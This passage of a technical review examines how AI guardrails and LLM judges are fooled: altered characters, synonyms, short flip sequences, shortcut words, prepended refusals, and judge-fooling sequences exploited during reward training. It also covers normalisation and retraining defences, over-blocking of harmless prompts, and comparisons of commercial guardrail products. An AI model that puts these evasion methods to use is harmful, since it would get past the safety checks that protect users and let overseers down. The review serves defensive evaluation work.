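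Llama Prompt Guard 2, the successor to the classifier that Hackett and colleagues tested, caught only 32.4% of injections in the altered set. Altered characters explain little of this poor result, because the classifier caught just 36.9% in the benchmark's main test. Llama Guard 3-1B did slightly better on the altered set (48.4%) than in the main test (42.0%). The two sets contain different mixtures of prompts, so small differences in these rates don't show the effect of altering characters.

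Shire and Kim used fixed alterations and no synonyms, so there is still no comparable retest of the word-level results for Protect AI. For hate speech, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) found OpenAI's newer moderation classifier only slightly more robust to deliberate alteration than its predecessor.

### Cleaning the text first

The easiest repair is to convert unusual characters into ordinary ones before the classifier reads them. Unicode defines standard ways to do this, called normalisation forms. The form NFC merges different encodings of the same character, such as "é" stored as one character or as "e" plus an accent. NFKC also merges variants, so full-width letters become ordinary ones. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, recommends NFC for general text and warns that NFKC loses information. For instance, NFKC turns "2⁵" into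 "25".

Neither form turns a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one, because the two are different letters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes another detector of AI-written text, therefore adds a table of look-alike characters. It applies the clean-up only when the detector is in use, because cleaning the training data would remove altered examples that the detector could learn from.

Normalisation takes very little computing. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) measured an added delay of less than 0.5% in a system that retrieves web documents for a language model. The bigger problem is that normalisation can damage text in languages other than English. A table that turned every Cyrillic look-alike into a Latin letter would garble ordinary Russian. Deleting accents turns the Spanish *año* ("year") into *ano* ("anus"), which a filter might then block. In Hindi, most vowels after a consonant are written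 as marks attached to it, so a program that removes all such marks also removes those vowels.

Stripping invisible characters causes similar trouble. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner to keep two parts of a word from running together, and the zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one family emoji. The input cleaner in *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, deletes both, along with control characters that keep mixed Arabic and English text in the right order. *Reverse CAPTCHA* recommends filtering the specific patterns that hidden messages use, and gives emoji as a reason not to remove whole categories of characters.

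An operator can spare users most of this damage by cleaning only the classifier's copy and sending the original to the protected model. But the model may then read text that the cleaner deleted from the classifier's copy. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both versions and raising an alert when cleaning removes control or formatting characters. Correct Persian would also trigger that alert, so it justifies a closer look at a message but is a poor reason to block it.

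Cleaning altered text helps more when the cleaner's designers anticipated the alterations. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) tested two cleaners on Laya, an open classifier that picks one of several named options. Across twelve character alterations, a fine-tuned version of Laya lost an average of 34.9% of its correct answers. A cleaner based on a few other alterations reduced the loss to 23.7%. A broader cleaner, whose designers knew which categories of alteration the test would include, reduced it to 1.5%.

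The broader cleaner's rules were narrower than the crude ones above. For example, it removed accents only after Latin letters. Accuracy on unaltered text did not change measurably, but the test had only 120 items in languages other than English, too few to determine the effect on accuracy for any one script.

Some alterations use only ordinary characters, so a cleaner has nothing to convert. For example, a Chinese writer can split the character 好 ("good") into its halves, 女 and 子. A warning about such disguises in an LLM judge's prompt can sometimes help. In *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a warning raised one family of models' accuracy on split characters from 67.0% to 78.0%. Developers have to retrain a small classifier that takes no instructions.

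### Training on altered text

Training works well against the kinds of alteration included in the training data. Shire and Kim trained three detectors on data that included the same kinds of character change as their test, and the detectors caught between 96.5% and 98.8% of the altered injections. Training may not help as much with unfamiliar changes. Khan and P trained Laya on typos, capitals, look-alikes and zero-width characters, but its losses to other character alterations fell by only 3.7 points, from about 35%. The broad cleaner was far more effective against those other alterations.

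Developers can add new alterations to a classifier's training data as they discover them. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that deletes instructions from the documents and tool results an AI agent reads. Expert attackers got past it by altering characters and by rephrasing. The researchers then retrained it on more examples, with random characters and formatting tags inserted, and it stopped all the earlier character-level attacks. Rephrasing remained a weakness, although only one of 360 submissions had succeeded that way.

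If a classifier sees altered text mainly in attacks, it may learn to treat odd characters as a sign of harm. The developers of HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a small guardrail for Russian and English, tried to prevent this by altering harmless examples as well. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, report these error rates on a set of Russian requests before and after eight alterations:

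| Requests | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Altered | 13.9% | 12.3% |

The highest false positive rate, 26.2%, was for Russian typed with the keyboard set to English, which turns the greeting "привет" into "ghbdtn". An earlier build missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed this way, partly because the training data had converted a few letters differently from the test. After the developers corrected the mismatch and rebalanced the data, the model missed 12.5%. Over six rounds of added data, however, the model repeatedly either caught more altered attacks but blocked more altered harmless requests, or blocked fewer harmless requests but missed more attacks. All the experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger one might avoid the trade-off.

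Training on altered text can also make a classifier worse at reading normal text. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), it raised two classifiers' accuracy on altered text by 45 and 59 points on one dataset, but lowered their accuracy on unaltered text by 6 and 11 points on another. Good coverage of local usage may make a classifier less sensitive to altered text. Random typos and capitals in Singapore English barely affected the classifier in *LionGuard 2* (2025), which was built for Singapore's languages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 87.1 to 85.6. The score of OpenAI's general moderation classifier fell from 64.0 to 52.2 on the same texts.

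Synonyms and paraphrases are harder to cover because there are so many ways to say the same thing. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) trained a detector of AI-written text on altered examples. Its AUROC was about 0.998 against simple character changes and 0.962 against synonyms. When set to flag 1% of human-written texts, it caught only 51% of paraphrased AI texts.

Pinneri and Louizos tried to train the reliance on wording out of their six guardrail models. For each answer, they collected n rewordings with scores p₁ to pₙ, chose a shared target score p̂, and trained the model to reduce its average distance from the target:

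L = (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) / n

When the target was the plain average of the scores, verdicts changed less often, but largely because the models drifted towards calling everything safe, and their accuracy fell. The researchers therefore usually set the target below the middle of the scores. For example, if a few rewordings scored much safer than the rest, they used the score a quarter of the way up from the bottom.

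With this target, all six models changed their verdicts less often. The rate for the larger Llama Guard 3 fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, averaged with equal weight across confidently safe, confidently unsafe and ambiguous answers. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose for five of the six.

The improvement was less consistent when the researchers restyled answers as legal prose, pirate talk or other styles absent from the training. Among answers that the models had confidently rated safe, the share with a changed verdict rose after training from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard 3 and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger version of IBM's Granite Guardian. The training could therefore lead a classifier to block more harmless answers from an assistant that writes in an unusual style.

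## Short sequences that flip a verdict

The spelling changes and synonyms in the last two sections alter the words a classifier relies on. Adding a few characters can also make a guardrail misjudge a text, even if the original wording is intact. *EchoGram* (Schulz and Yeung, 2025) called these short sequences flip tokens. They change the guardrail's verdict without changing what the text asks for, and many look like nonsense. A month later, *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reported a similar weakness in LLM judges.

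### Where the weight comes from

Suppose the web forum's developers rebuild their classifier. They take advertisements from a spam archive and harmless posts from a gardening club's newsletter. The newsletter software ends some messages with the code "qz7", which therefore appears in 6.1% of the harmless examples. It also appears, by coincidence, in 0.5% of the advertisements. One simple kind of classifier sets a sequence's weight to the logarithm of the ratio between those rates:

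w = ln(0.5% ÷ 6.1%) ≈ −2.5

An advertiser who adds the code to a post gets this result:

| Text | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| The same advertisement with "qz7" | 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 0.38 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the forum now publishes the advertisement. The code has nothing to do with gadgets or gardening, but in the training data it was good evidence of a text's source, and the source determined the label. A more blatant advertisement, with a logit of 4.0 before the code is added, would still score 0.82 with it and be blocked.

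According to Schulz and Yeung, developers of real guardrails typically build their training data in the same way, by labeling entire datasets as harmless or malicious. The harmless text often comes from collections used to train language models and the malicious text from prompt injection contests and lists of jailbreaks, so the two differ in much more than harmfulness.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how easy the sources are to tell apart. He assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, and most of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A simple classifier correctly identified a text's dataset 96.6% of the time from a language model's internal representation of the text.

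Fomin then trained detectors of malicious prompts on the same kind of representation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts. When he left out one dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. On Mosscap, the source of HiddenLayer's injection samples for TokenBreak, the share of prompts caught fell from 99.5% to 79.4%, although the two figures come from different samples.

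He also looked for features that owed their weight to a single dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i, the feature's retention is the lowest ratio over all the datasets:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ ÷ wⱼ)

A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. The forum's "qz7" would have a retention near 0, since its weight comes entirely from the newsletter. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in each detector, 14 had a retention below 0.5 for Llama and 22 for Gemma 3 27B. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the Llama share is 14% at 0.3, 28% at 0.5 and 56% at 0.7.

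Removing those 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features took over their role. Fomin therefore does not claim that they cause the drop on unfamiliar datasets. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their data sources didn't eliminate that drop either. None of these experiments tested added sequences, but they suggest that developers can't repair a classifier just by deleting its suspicious features one by one.

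### Ordinary words and polite refusals

A feature that predicts the label in the training data for the wrong reason is a shortcut, the term used in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks (2020)*. Shortcuts need not be strange codes. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for everyday words that had become evidence for one label, using a measure called local mutual information:

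LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) ÷ p(y))

Here p(w, y) is how often the word w occurs together with the label y, and the fraction compares how common the label is among occurrences of that word with how common it is overall. A word gets a high value if it is frequent and occurs disproportionately often with the label. In the training data of WildGuard, an open guardrail model, harmless examples were typically questions and harmful ones were commands, so the model can misclassify a harmless command as harmful. One example in the paper is a request for a social media campaign about obesity, which was wrongly rejected.

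Tasawong and colleagues made jumbles of words associated with the harmful label. The jumbles contained no requests, yet WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard generally flagged more of them as they grew longer. The researchers also added up to 100 words associated with the harmless label to each of 683 harmful prompts from a benchmark. NemoGuard then missed as many as 135 of the prompts, compared with about 40 expected from its ordinary detection rate on that benchmark. WildGuard missed as many as 20, compared with about 5 expected, so the added words affected it very little.

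The researchers tried to subtract the influence of words associated with harmful or harmless prompts without retraining the classifier. They shuffled each prompt's words, which destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and subtracted part of the shuffled version's score from the original score. At full strength, correcting for harmful-associated words raised the share of WildGuard's flags that were correct from 69.2% to 75.0%, but cut the share of harmful prompts it caught from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for harmless-associated words lowered the first share and raised the second. Each correction involved a tradeoff because the classifier's reliance on these words had produced some correct verdicts as well as wrong ones.

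Detectors built on a language model's internal states may depend on vocabulary even more. In *The Illusion of Intent* (2026), their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after word cues were removed. A score that far below chance means the detectors were usually ranking harmless texts as more dangerous than harmful ones.

Output filters show the clearest link between a gap in the training data and a flipped verdict. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted 10,651 refusals among the answers to harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data, all labelled "unharmful". This happens because developers get safe answers from models trained to refuse and harmful answers from models without that training. The data therefore contains no answer that refuses and then gives harmful help.

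To test whether guardrails had learned this, the researchers added a stock refusal to the start of harmful answers. They tried three refusals and, as a control, three other sentences, including one saying that Paris is the capital of France. The table shows the share of harmful answers for which at least one of the three changed the verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guardrail | Refusals in its training data | Refusal added | Control sentence added |
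|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | All labelled harmless | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 99.4% labelled harmless | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 99.4% labelled harmless | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Supplemented with other kinds of safe answer | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Supplemented with other kinds of safe answer | 4.93% | 3.55% |

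These percentages understate the effect on WildGuard, because it originally caught only 67.4% of the harmful answers. Of those it did catch, about 56% passed when a refusal was attached. Attaching a refusal had little more effect on the two Nemotron models than attaching a remark about Paris. Their developers had added synthetic data to the training set, consisting of 5,200 safe answers that offered alternatives, explained the harm or changed the subject. The result is what one would expect if the extra data made the models harder to fool, but it doesn't prove that, because the models also differ in other ways.

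### What EchoGram showed

Schulz and Yeung first saw a flipped verdict in an older version of HiddenLayer's own prompt injection classifier. A short string unrelated to the request made the classifier let a simple injection through. They also show flipped verdicts in an unnamed commercial classifier and in Qwen3Guard, an open LLM judge that labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. In the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, single sequences changed some verdicts and a combination of sequences changed more. The same combination also changed verdicts in the 4-billion-parameter version.

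Schulz and Yeung think this transfer suggests that the flaw comes from the training rather than the model's size. That is plausible, but size also seems to matter. When Feng and colleagues added refusals at the start, middle or end of harmful answers in two test sets, the 0.6B Qwen3Guard changed its verdict an average of 7 percentage points more often than the 8B version.

EchoGram's public account gives only examples, with no overall flip rate, so readers can't tell whether the sequences work on most harmful prompts or on a few that were already near the threshold. The slides for a later talk, *A Structural Analysis of AI Guardrail Weaknesses via EchoGram (2026)*, don't give a rate either. The account also has no control with random text of the same length. Feng and colleagues' control sentences changed up to 5.67% of verdicts in the table above, so some flips would probably occur whatever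 text was added.

HiddenLayer sells guardrails, so reporting hidden flaws in other guardrails helps its business, though it included its own product among the flawed ones. It also claims more broadly that guardrails of the kind that defend GPT-4, Claude and Gemini can be "quietly turned against themselves", but its published examples do not identify any of those models' guardrails as a target.

The examples also don't show how often a prompt still works after it passes the classifier. Schulz and Yeung argue that a language model ignores a nonsensical addition and carries out the rest of the prompt, and they give one example with GPT-4o. This seems likely for a short addition, because it leaves the original request intact.

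### Raising false alarms on purpose

Sequences that are more common in malicious training data than in benign data raise a text's score. If a harmless forum post has a logit of −1.0 and someone adds a sequence with a weight of 2.5, the post's score rises from 0.27 to 0.82 and the forum blocks it. Schulz and Yeung wrote harmless queries containing such sequences, some in natural-looking sentences, and an open-source injection classifier flagged them as attacks.

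An attacker might deliberately trigger false positives to wear out the people who review a guardrail's alerts. Suppose a security team gets 50 alerts a day, 25 of them real attacks. If someone adds 950 harmless messages that set off the classifier, only one alert in 40 is real. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword (2024)* describes another use of false positives, in which an attacker makes a safeguard block other people's legitimate requests.

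Ordinary users can trigger the same flags by accident. *InjecGuard (2024)* calls this over-defence, and shows Protect AI's version 2 and Meta's Prompt Guard rejecting a harmless instruction because it contained one verb common in injections. Its test set, NotInject, consists of harmless prompts with one, two or three such words. In *Safety Reconstructed (2026)*, IBM's Granite guardrail flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. WildGuard's rate rose from 0.88% to 2.65% and Qwen3Guard's from zero to 3.54%, but 3.54% is only four prompts.

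Google's ShieldGemma flagged none of the NotInject prompts, but a guardrail can achieve that partly by flagging fewer prompts of every kind. On the six benchmarks that Tasawong and colleagues used, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma caught an average of 66.2% of harmful prompts, compared with WildGuard's 93.6%.

### A judge's last step

The last step of an LLM judge is as simple as the forum's classifier, although the judge can take a whole text into account and so seems harder to fool with a stray sequence. Before the judge writes its verdict, its layers turn the text into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. The model also has a separate list of weights for each token it could write. To compute a token's logit, it multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the products.

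If the judge has to answer "Yes" to approve a text and "No" to reject it, the gap between those two logits decides the verdict, as with Llama Guard's "safe" and "unsafe":

F = z_no − z_yes ≈ (w_no − w_yes) · h + b

The judge rejects the text if F is positive and approves it if F is negative. For example, suppose the hidden state h has only two numbers, (3, 1), the weights for "No" minus those for "Yes" are (1, −1), and b is 0. Then F is 3 − 1 = 2, and the judge rejects the text. If an added sequence changes h to (2, 2.5), F becomes −0.5 and the judge approves. Unlike "qz7", the sequence has no fixed weight, because the earlier layers combine it with everything else in the text. It can still flip the verdict by moving h far enough in one direction, even if it doesn't make the rest of the text look any better.

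A guardrail could therefore pass a text even though its internal state contains signs of harm. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, looked for such cases in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained a small classifier on plain text to recognise harmful requests from each guardrail's internal state, then applied it to requests with zero-width characters between the letters. For 8 of 100 harmful requests in one guardrail and 7 in the other, the small classifier recognised the harm but the guardrail's verdict was "safe". The counts were 17 and 23 before the researchers kept the tested requests out of the small classifier's training data. They point out that a guardrail might be unable to use information that a separate classifier can find. They also tested disguised text rather than flip tokens, so the result illustrates how a verdict can go wrong at the last step but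 doesn't show that flip tokens work this way.

Li and colleagues measured how successful sequences changed the hidden state in three models. A single direction accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in those changes, while random changes would give a few hundredths of a percent. On average, the changes also pointed away from "No" more than chance would explain. But the researchers measured only sequences that had flipped a verdict, and a flip from "No" to "Yes" requires F to fall, so some of this alignment was guaranteed. They acknowledge this selection and don't present the alignment as proof of the mechanism.

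### Judging answers and judging safety

In the AdvJudge-Zero experiments, each judge received a question, most often in mathematics, with a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct. A false positive here is a wrong answer that the judge approves, so it corresponds to a false negative in a guardrail. Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. The false positive rate was above 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations, and was 69.34% and 79.45% in the other two.

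These rates are so high partly because the test counted a wrong answer as approved if any sequence in a large collection got it approved. The 99.85% rate for Llama 3.3 70B on the MATH questions required 936 sequences. The top-ranked sequence alone had a rate of 32.7%, and the top 70 together had 71.0%.

Second, the sequence replaced the entire answer, so the judge approved text that contained no solution. That is alarming for anyone who uses judges to grade work, but it is not much like an attack on a guardrail, where the attacker has to leave the harmful request in the text. In a revised version of the paper, Li and colleagues instead added each sequence to a plausible wrong answer. The combined rate was then 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialised judge based on Llama, 27.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, and 0% to 23% for judges based on Qwen and Gemma.

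Among the specialised judges in the original test, Omni-Judge approved between 49% and 99.8% of the wrong answers, depending on the question set, while the other three never approved more than 11%. The sequences came from the general-purpose models, so sequences made for a particular judge might fool it more often. In one such test, a different kind of manipulation led general-verifier, the most robust judge, to approve 32% of wrong answers on MATH.

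Li, Wu and Liu work for Palo Alto Networks, and the company's research team carried their result over to security. Unit 42's *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, published in March 2026, describes AI judges as security gatekeepers and reports a 99% success rate in getting past their controls. The paper itself excludes safety filters and leaves them to future work. The two accounts compare as follows:

| | Li and colleagues | Unit 42 |
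|---|---|---|
| Question for the judge | Is this answer correct? | Does this text comply with policy, and is it good? |
| Models | Ten named models, all open | Three broad categories, no names |
| Evidence | Rates for each model and question set | One overall figure, 99% |
| Effect of retraining | Rates for old and new sequences | "Near zero" |

Unit 42's 99% is close to the paper's averages on two sets of mathematics problems, 98.64% and 99.91%, and may come from the same experiments, but Unit 42 does not say whether it does. If Unit 42 ran separate tests on safety judges, it has not published the number of prompts, the policies or a control. The figure is therefore weak evidence about guardrails, although the shared design of LLM judges gives some reason to expect the same kind of error.

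The post also says its tool interacts with a model strictly as a user would, but the tool depends on the gap between two logits, which a hosted guardrail does not reveal if it returns only a verdict. The post claims that very large models give such attacks more opportunities. In the paper, the 70B Llama model had a higher rate than the 3B model on three sets of questions, though two of those increases were small, and a lower rate on the fourth. Among guardrails, Feng and colleagues generally found the smaller versions easier to flip.

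News coverage broadened the claim further. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Discover Major Security Gaps in LLM Guardrails* listed commercial language models among those with a 99% success rate. Unit 42's corresponding category was models with more than 70 billion parameters, and the paper tested only models that anyone can download.

### Retraining on the sequences

Li and colleagues tried to repair Omni-Judge, the weakest of the specialised judges, with a brief round of extra training. Half of the examples were correct answers. The other half were wrong answers with sequences from the collection, labelled as wrong. The results in the first version of the paper were impressive:

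| Question set | Wrong answers approved, before | After | Correct answers approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 96.46% | 1.80% | 95.43% | 100.00% |
| MATH | 99.41% | 5.62% | 99.47% | 99.96% |
| GSM8K | 99.79% | 6.38% | 99.34% | 100.00% |
| Multi-subject | 49.47% | 0.96% | 99.66% | 99.95% |

However, the training and test sequences came from the same collection, so the judge may have learned to reject those particular sequences. In the revised version, the researchers tested for this with sequences they had set aside before retraining and a second set of 3,954, assembled later, that were not in the original collection. The table gives the share of wrong answers that the judge approved with at least one sequence, averaged over the four sets of questions.

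| Retrained judge | Sequences set aside | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, standard training | 32.25% | 31.00% |
| Omni-Judge, more varied training | 10.00% | 12.25% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 0.50% | 8.75% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.42% | 10.25% |

The protection carries over only partly to new sequences. Rates were "near zero" only for the two Qwen judges on the first test, and for none of the four judges on the second. Omni-Judge with standard training also did far worse than its average on the multi-subject questions, with a rate of 82%, which more varied training cut to 16%. All four judges still approved every correct answer. These rates are close to the worst case because they assume an attacker can choose from thousands of sequences. An attacker with a single attempt would succeed much less often.

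Training a judge on more sequences can undo an earlier improvement. When Li and colleagues trained Omni-Judge on 5 sequences, it approved 1.25% of wrong answers with sequences left out of its training. The rate was 12.50% with 20 training sequences and 99.92% with 50. They attribute this to the mixture of sequences in Omni-Judge's training set. The same experiment on Qwen2.5-RLVR gave rates of 0.5% to 1% throughout. A developer who retrains a judge therefore needs to test each new version on sequences left out of the training.

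The paper is mainly concerned with judges used in training, where a model is rewarded for each answer the judge approves and can learn to win approval without solving the problem. The researchers trained a small model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, ten times with an ordinary judge and ten times with a retrained one. The median number of wrong answers approved, out of 8,000, fell from 86 with the ordinary judge to 17 with the retrained one. General-verifier did badly as a training judge, although it had resisted nearly all the sequences in the original test. When the small model left out the answer, General-verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved it, and about half of all outputs were wrongly approved. Resistance to one set of sequences is evidently weak evidence that a judge has no other weaknesses.

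None of these retraining results come from a guardrail. The nearest test on guardrails is a repair that Feng and colleagues tried on seven of their nine models. They switched off the internal components most responsible for the effect of an added refusal, without retraining the rest. These made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they considered. Refusals at the start of an answer had flipped an average of 16.39% of verdicts on harmful answers before the repair, and flipped 3.44% after it. The repair also helped when the refusal came in the middle or at the end, although they had chosen the components using only refusals at the start.

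The repaired guardrails caught more harmful answers overall, but some became more likely to flag harmless ones. After the repair, the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 caught 77.3% of the harmful answers in one test set, up from 62.4%. The published scores imply that the share of its flags that were correct fell from about 83% to 71%.

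## What comparisons of guardrail products have measured

Commercial guardrails also differ in how much harmless text they block. In a comparison finished before 10 March 2025, Unit 42 tested the built-in guardrails of three large cloud platforms. Two of the platforms caught almost the same number of jailbreaks (112 and 114 out of 123), but one blocked 6 of 1,000 harmless prompts and the other blocked 131.

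### Three platforms, one set of prompts

Unit 42 refers to the platforms only by number. It ran the same language model behind all three, switched on every safety filter and chose the strictest settings. The harmless prompts were mostly general-knowledge questions, mathematics problems, Python code to review and requests for images. Some contained alarming words in innocent contexts, such as a question about what a "kill switch" is. The jailbreaks came from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and Unit 42 used only those that human reviewers had previously judged successful.

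The input filters blocked these numbers of prompts:

| Prompts blocked at the input | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, out of 123 | 65 (52.8%) | 112 (91.1%) | 114 (92.7%) |
| Harmless prompts, out of 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) | 131 (13.1%) |
| – code review | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| – mathematics | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| – general knowledge | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| – images | 0 | 0 | 5 |

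All seven of the harmless prompts that Platforms 1 and 2 blocked were requests to review code, including one for a script that only drew charts of a machine learning model's output. Unit 42 suspects that the filters misclassify certain keywords or formats as attempts to exploit software. Platform 3 blocked code too, but nearly three quarters of its false alarms were mathematics questions, so its false alarm rate of 13.1% depends heavily on how many of those the test contained. The rate would probably be higher for a homework assistant and lower for a hotel booking service.

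Platform 3's lead over Platform 2 on jailbreaks, 114 of 123 prompts against 112, is small enough to be chance. Both received the same prompts, so only those on which their verdicts differed can show which is better. In the case most favourable to Platform 3, there were two such prompts and it caught both. If the platforms were equally good, the same one would catch both prompts half the time. Considered separately, Platform 2's result is consistent with a true detection rate of about 85% to 95%, and Platform 3's with about 87% to 96%. The gap on harmless prompts, 131 against 6, is far too large to be chance.

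The output filters stopped two answers to jailbreaks on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. They had few harmful answers to stop because the language model itself refused most jailbreaks. In a test with the input filters switched off, it refused 109 of the 123. The output filters on the three platforms stopped 9, 13 and 8, respectively, of the 14 harmful answers it gave. The first set of counts apparently covers only jailbreaks that had already passed an input filter, though Unit 42 doesn't explain the difference. Its figures for Platform 1's input filter, 65 jailbreaks blocked and 51 missed, add up to 116 rather than 123.

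Fourteen answers are too few to rank the output filters, and a less cautious model would have produced more harmful answers to test them on. The filters raised very few false alarms, as expected, since nearly every answer to a harmless question is harmless. Wang and colleagues found a similar advantage with a harder set of 1,000 harmless prompts worded to look toxic. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of them as an input filter but fewer than 5% when also given the answer.

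### How many alarms are real

Jailbreaks made up 11% of Unit 42's prompts. Attacks are usually much rarer in ordinary use, so most alarms may be false, as in the earlier example. The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If a is the share of prompts that are attacks, c the share of attacks the guardrail catches and f its false positive rate, then:

precision = a × c ÷ (a × c + (1 − a) × f)

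Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. For Platform 2, the calculation is 0.001 × 0.911 ÷ (0.001 × 0.911 + 0.999 × 0.006), which comes to about 0.13. For a million prompts, the three input filters would produce these results:

| Per million prompts | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked, out of 1,000 | 528 | 911 | 927 |
| Harmless prompts blocked, out of 999,000 | 999 | 5,994 | 130,869 |
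| Share of alarms that are real | 35% | 13% | 0.7% |
| False alarms for each real one | 1.9 | 6.6 | 141 |

Platform 3 would block about 125,000 more harmless prompts than Platform 2 to stop 16 more attacks, and Unit 42's test is too small to show that Platform 3 would stop those additional attacks.

Platform 1's 35% is the least certain figure because it depends on a single false alarm in 1,000 prompts, which is consistent with a true rate between 0.02% and 0.56%. The share of its alarms that are real would be about 75% at the lower rate and 9% at the higher one. Platform 1 also lets nearly half the jailbreaks through, so its alarms are more often real partly because it raises so few.

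A detector with a good overall score can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that read the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were real when 2% of the records contained an attack, and only 0.4% were real when one record in 1,000 did.

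A detector's precision depends on the kind of harmless text it screens as well as the quantity. In the same study, the detector's precision at a 2% attack rate would have been 11.7% if all the harmless records had been ordinary, and 3.9% if all of them had resembled attacks.

Shire and Kim found an even larger difference with prompts. One of the injection detectors they trained flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31% of a difficult set of harmless prompts that mentioned security, system instructions and similar topics. It still had an F1 score of 0.988 on the main test. Vocabulary is part of the problem, since a crude list of keywords and patterns flagged 23% of the harmless prompts in the difficult set while catching only 3.5% of attacks. The same guardrail could therefore raise many more false alarms at a software company's help desk than on a recipe site.

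### The same products in other tests

In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) identified 13 guardrail tools on the market but tested only seven, because many commercial providers didn't take part. They wrote or generated 500 prompts for four imaginary applications, including a translator and a personal finance assistant. For its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, the consulting firm Wavestone ran nine tools with their default settings. In *Inside AI Guardrails*, Sendín (2026) compared four commercial products for the AI company ML6, using about 80,000 Dutch prompts.

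*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It covers 33 systems, including general language models prompted as judges, and gives a margin of error for every rate in its rankings. None of its three authors works for a guardrail vendor. Wang and colleagues' 2025 survey mostly covers research designs and open models, and compares 13 configurations on nine sets of jailbreaks.

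These studies favoured different guardrails:

| Study | Share of test prompts that were harmful | What did best |
|---|---|---|
| Palit and Woods | 76% | Lakera Guard and Protect AI's LLM Guard |
| Wavestone | About a third | The filters from Amazon, Microsoft and Google |
| Sendín | 37% | Cisco AI Defense |
| Waibl and colleagues, harmful requests | 79% | Qwen3Guard, level with two general models |
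| Waibl and colleagues, prompt injections | Two public sets | Lakera Guard and PIGuard |
| Wang and colleagues | Separate sets | Prompt Guard overall, GuardReasoner for preventing harmful answers |

Some of the results conflict. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails blocked the most malicious prompts in Wavestone's main test, but in Sendín's test it caught 32.7% of harmful prompts, fewer than any of the other three products. LLM Guard was one of Palit and Woods's two favourites, but in Wavestone's test it labelled every prompt harmless.

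Lakera Guard appears in several tests, and its results vary enormously:

| Test of Lakera Guard | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Palit and Woods, prompts alone | 50.1% | 5.7% |
| Palit and Woods, with the application's instructions | 70.9% | 14.0% |
| Palit and Woods, public injection set | 70.7% | 0.7% |
| Waibl and colleagues, harmful requests | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| Waibl and colleagues, prompt injections | 95.6% | 14.4% |
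| Waibl and colleagues, jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |

Lakera Guard may have changed between the two studies. Palit and Woods searched for tools in 2024 and list it as updated daily, while Waibl and colleagues published in June 2026. But changes to the product can't explain why its false positive rate ranges from 14.4% to 81.9% within a single study.

### What the score rewards

Several of the comparisons rank products by F1. If p is precision and c is again the share of attacks caught, then:

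F1 = 2 × p × c ÷ (p + c)

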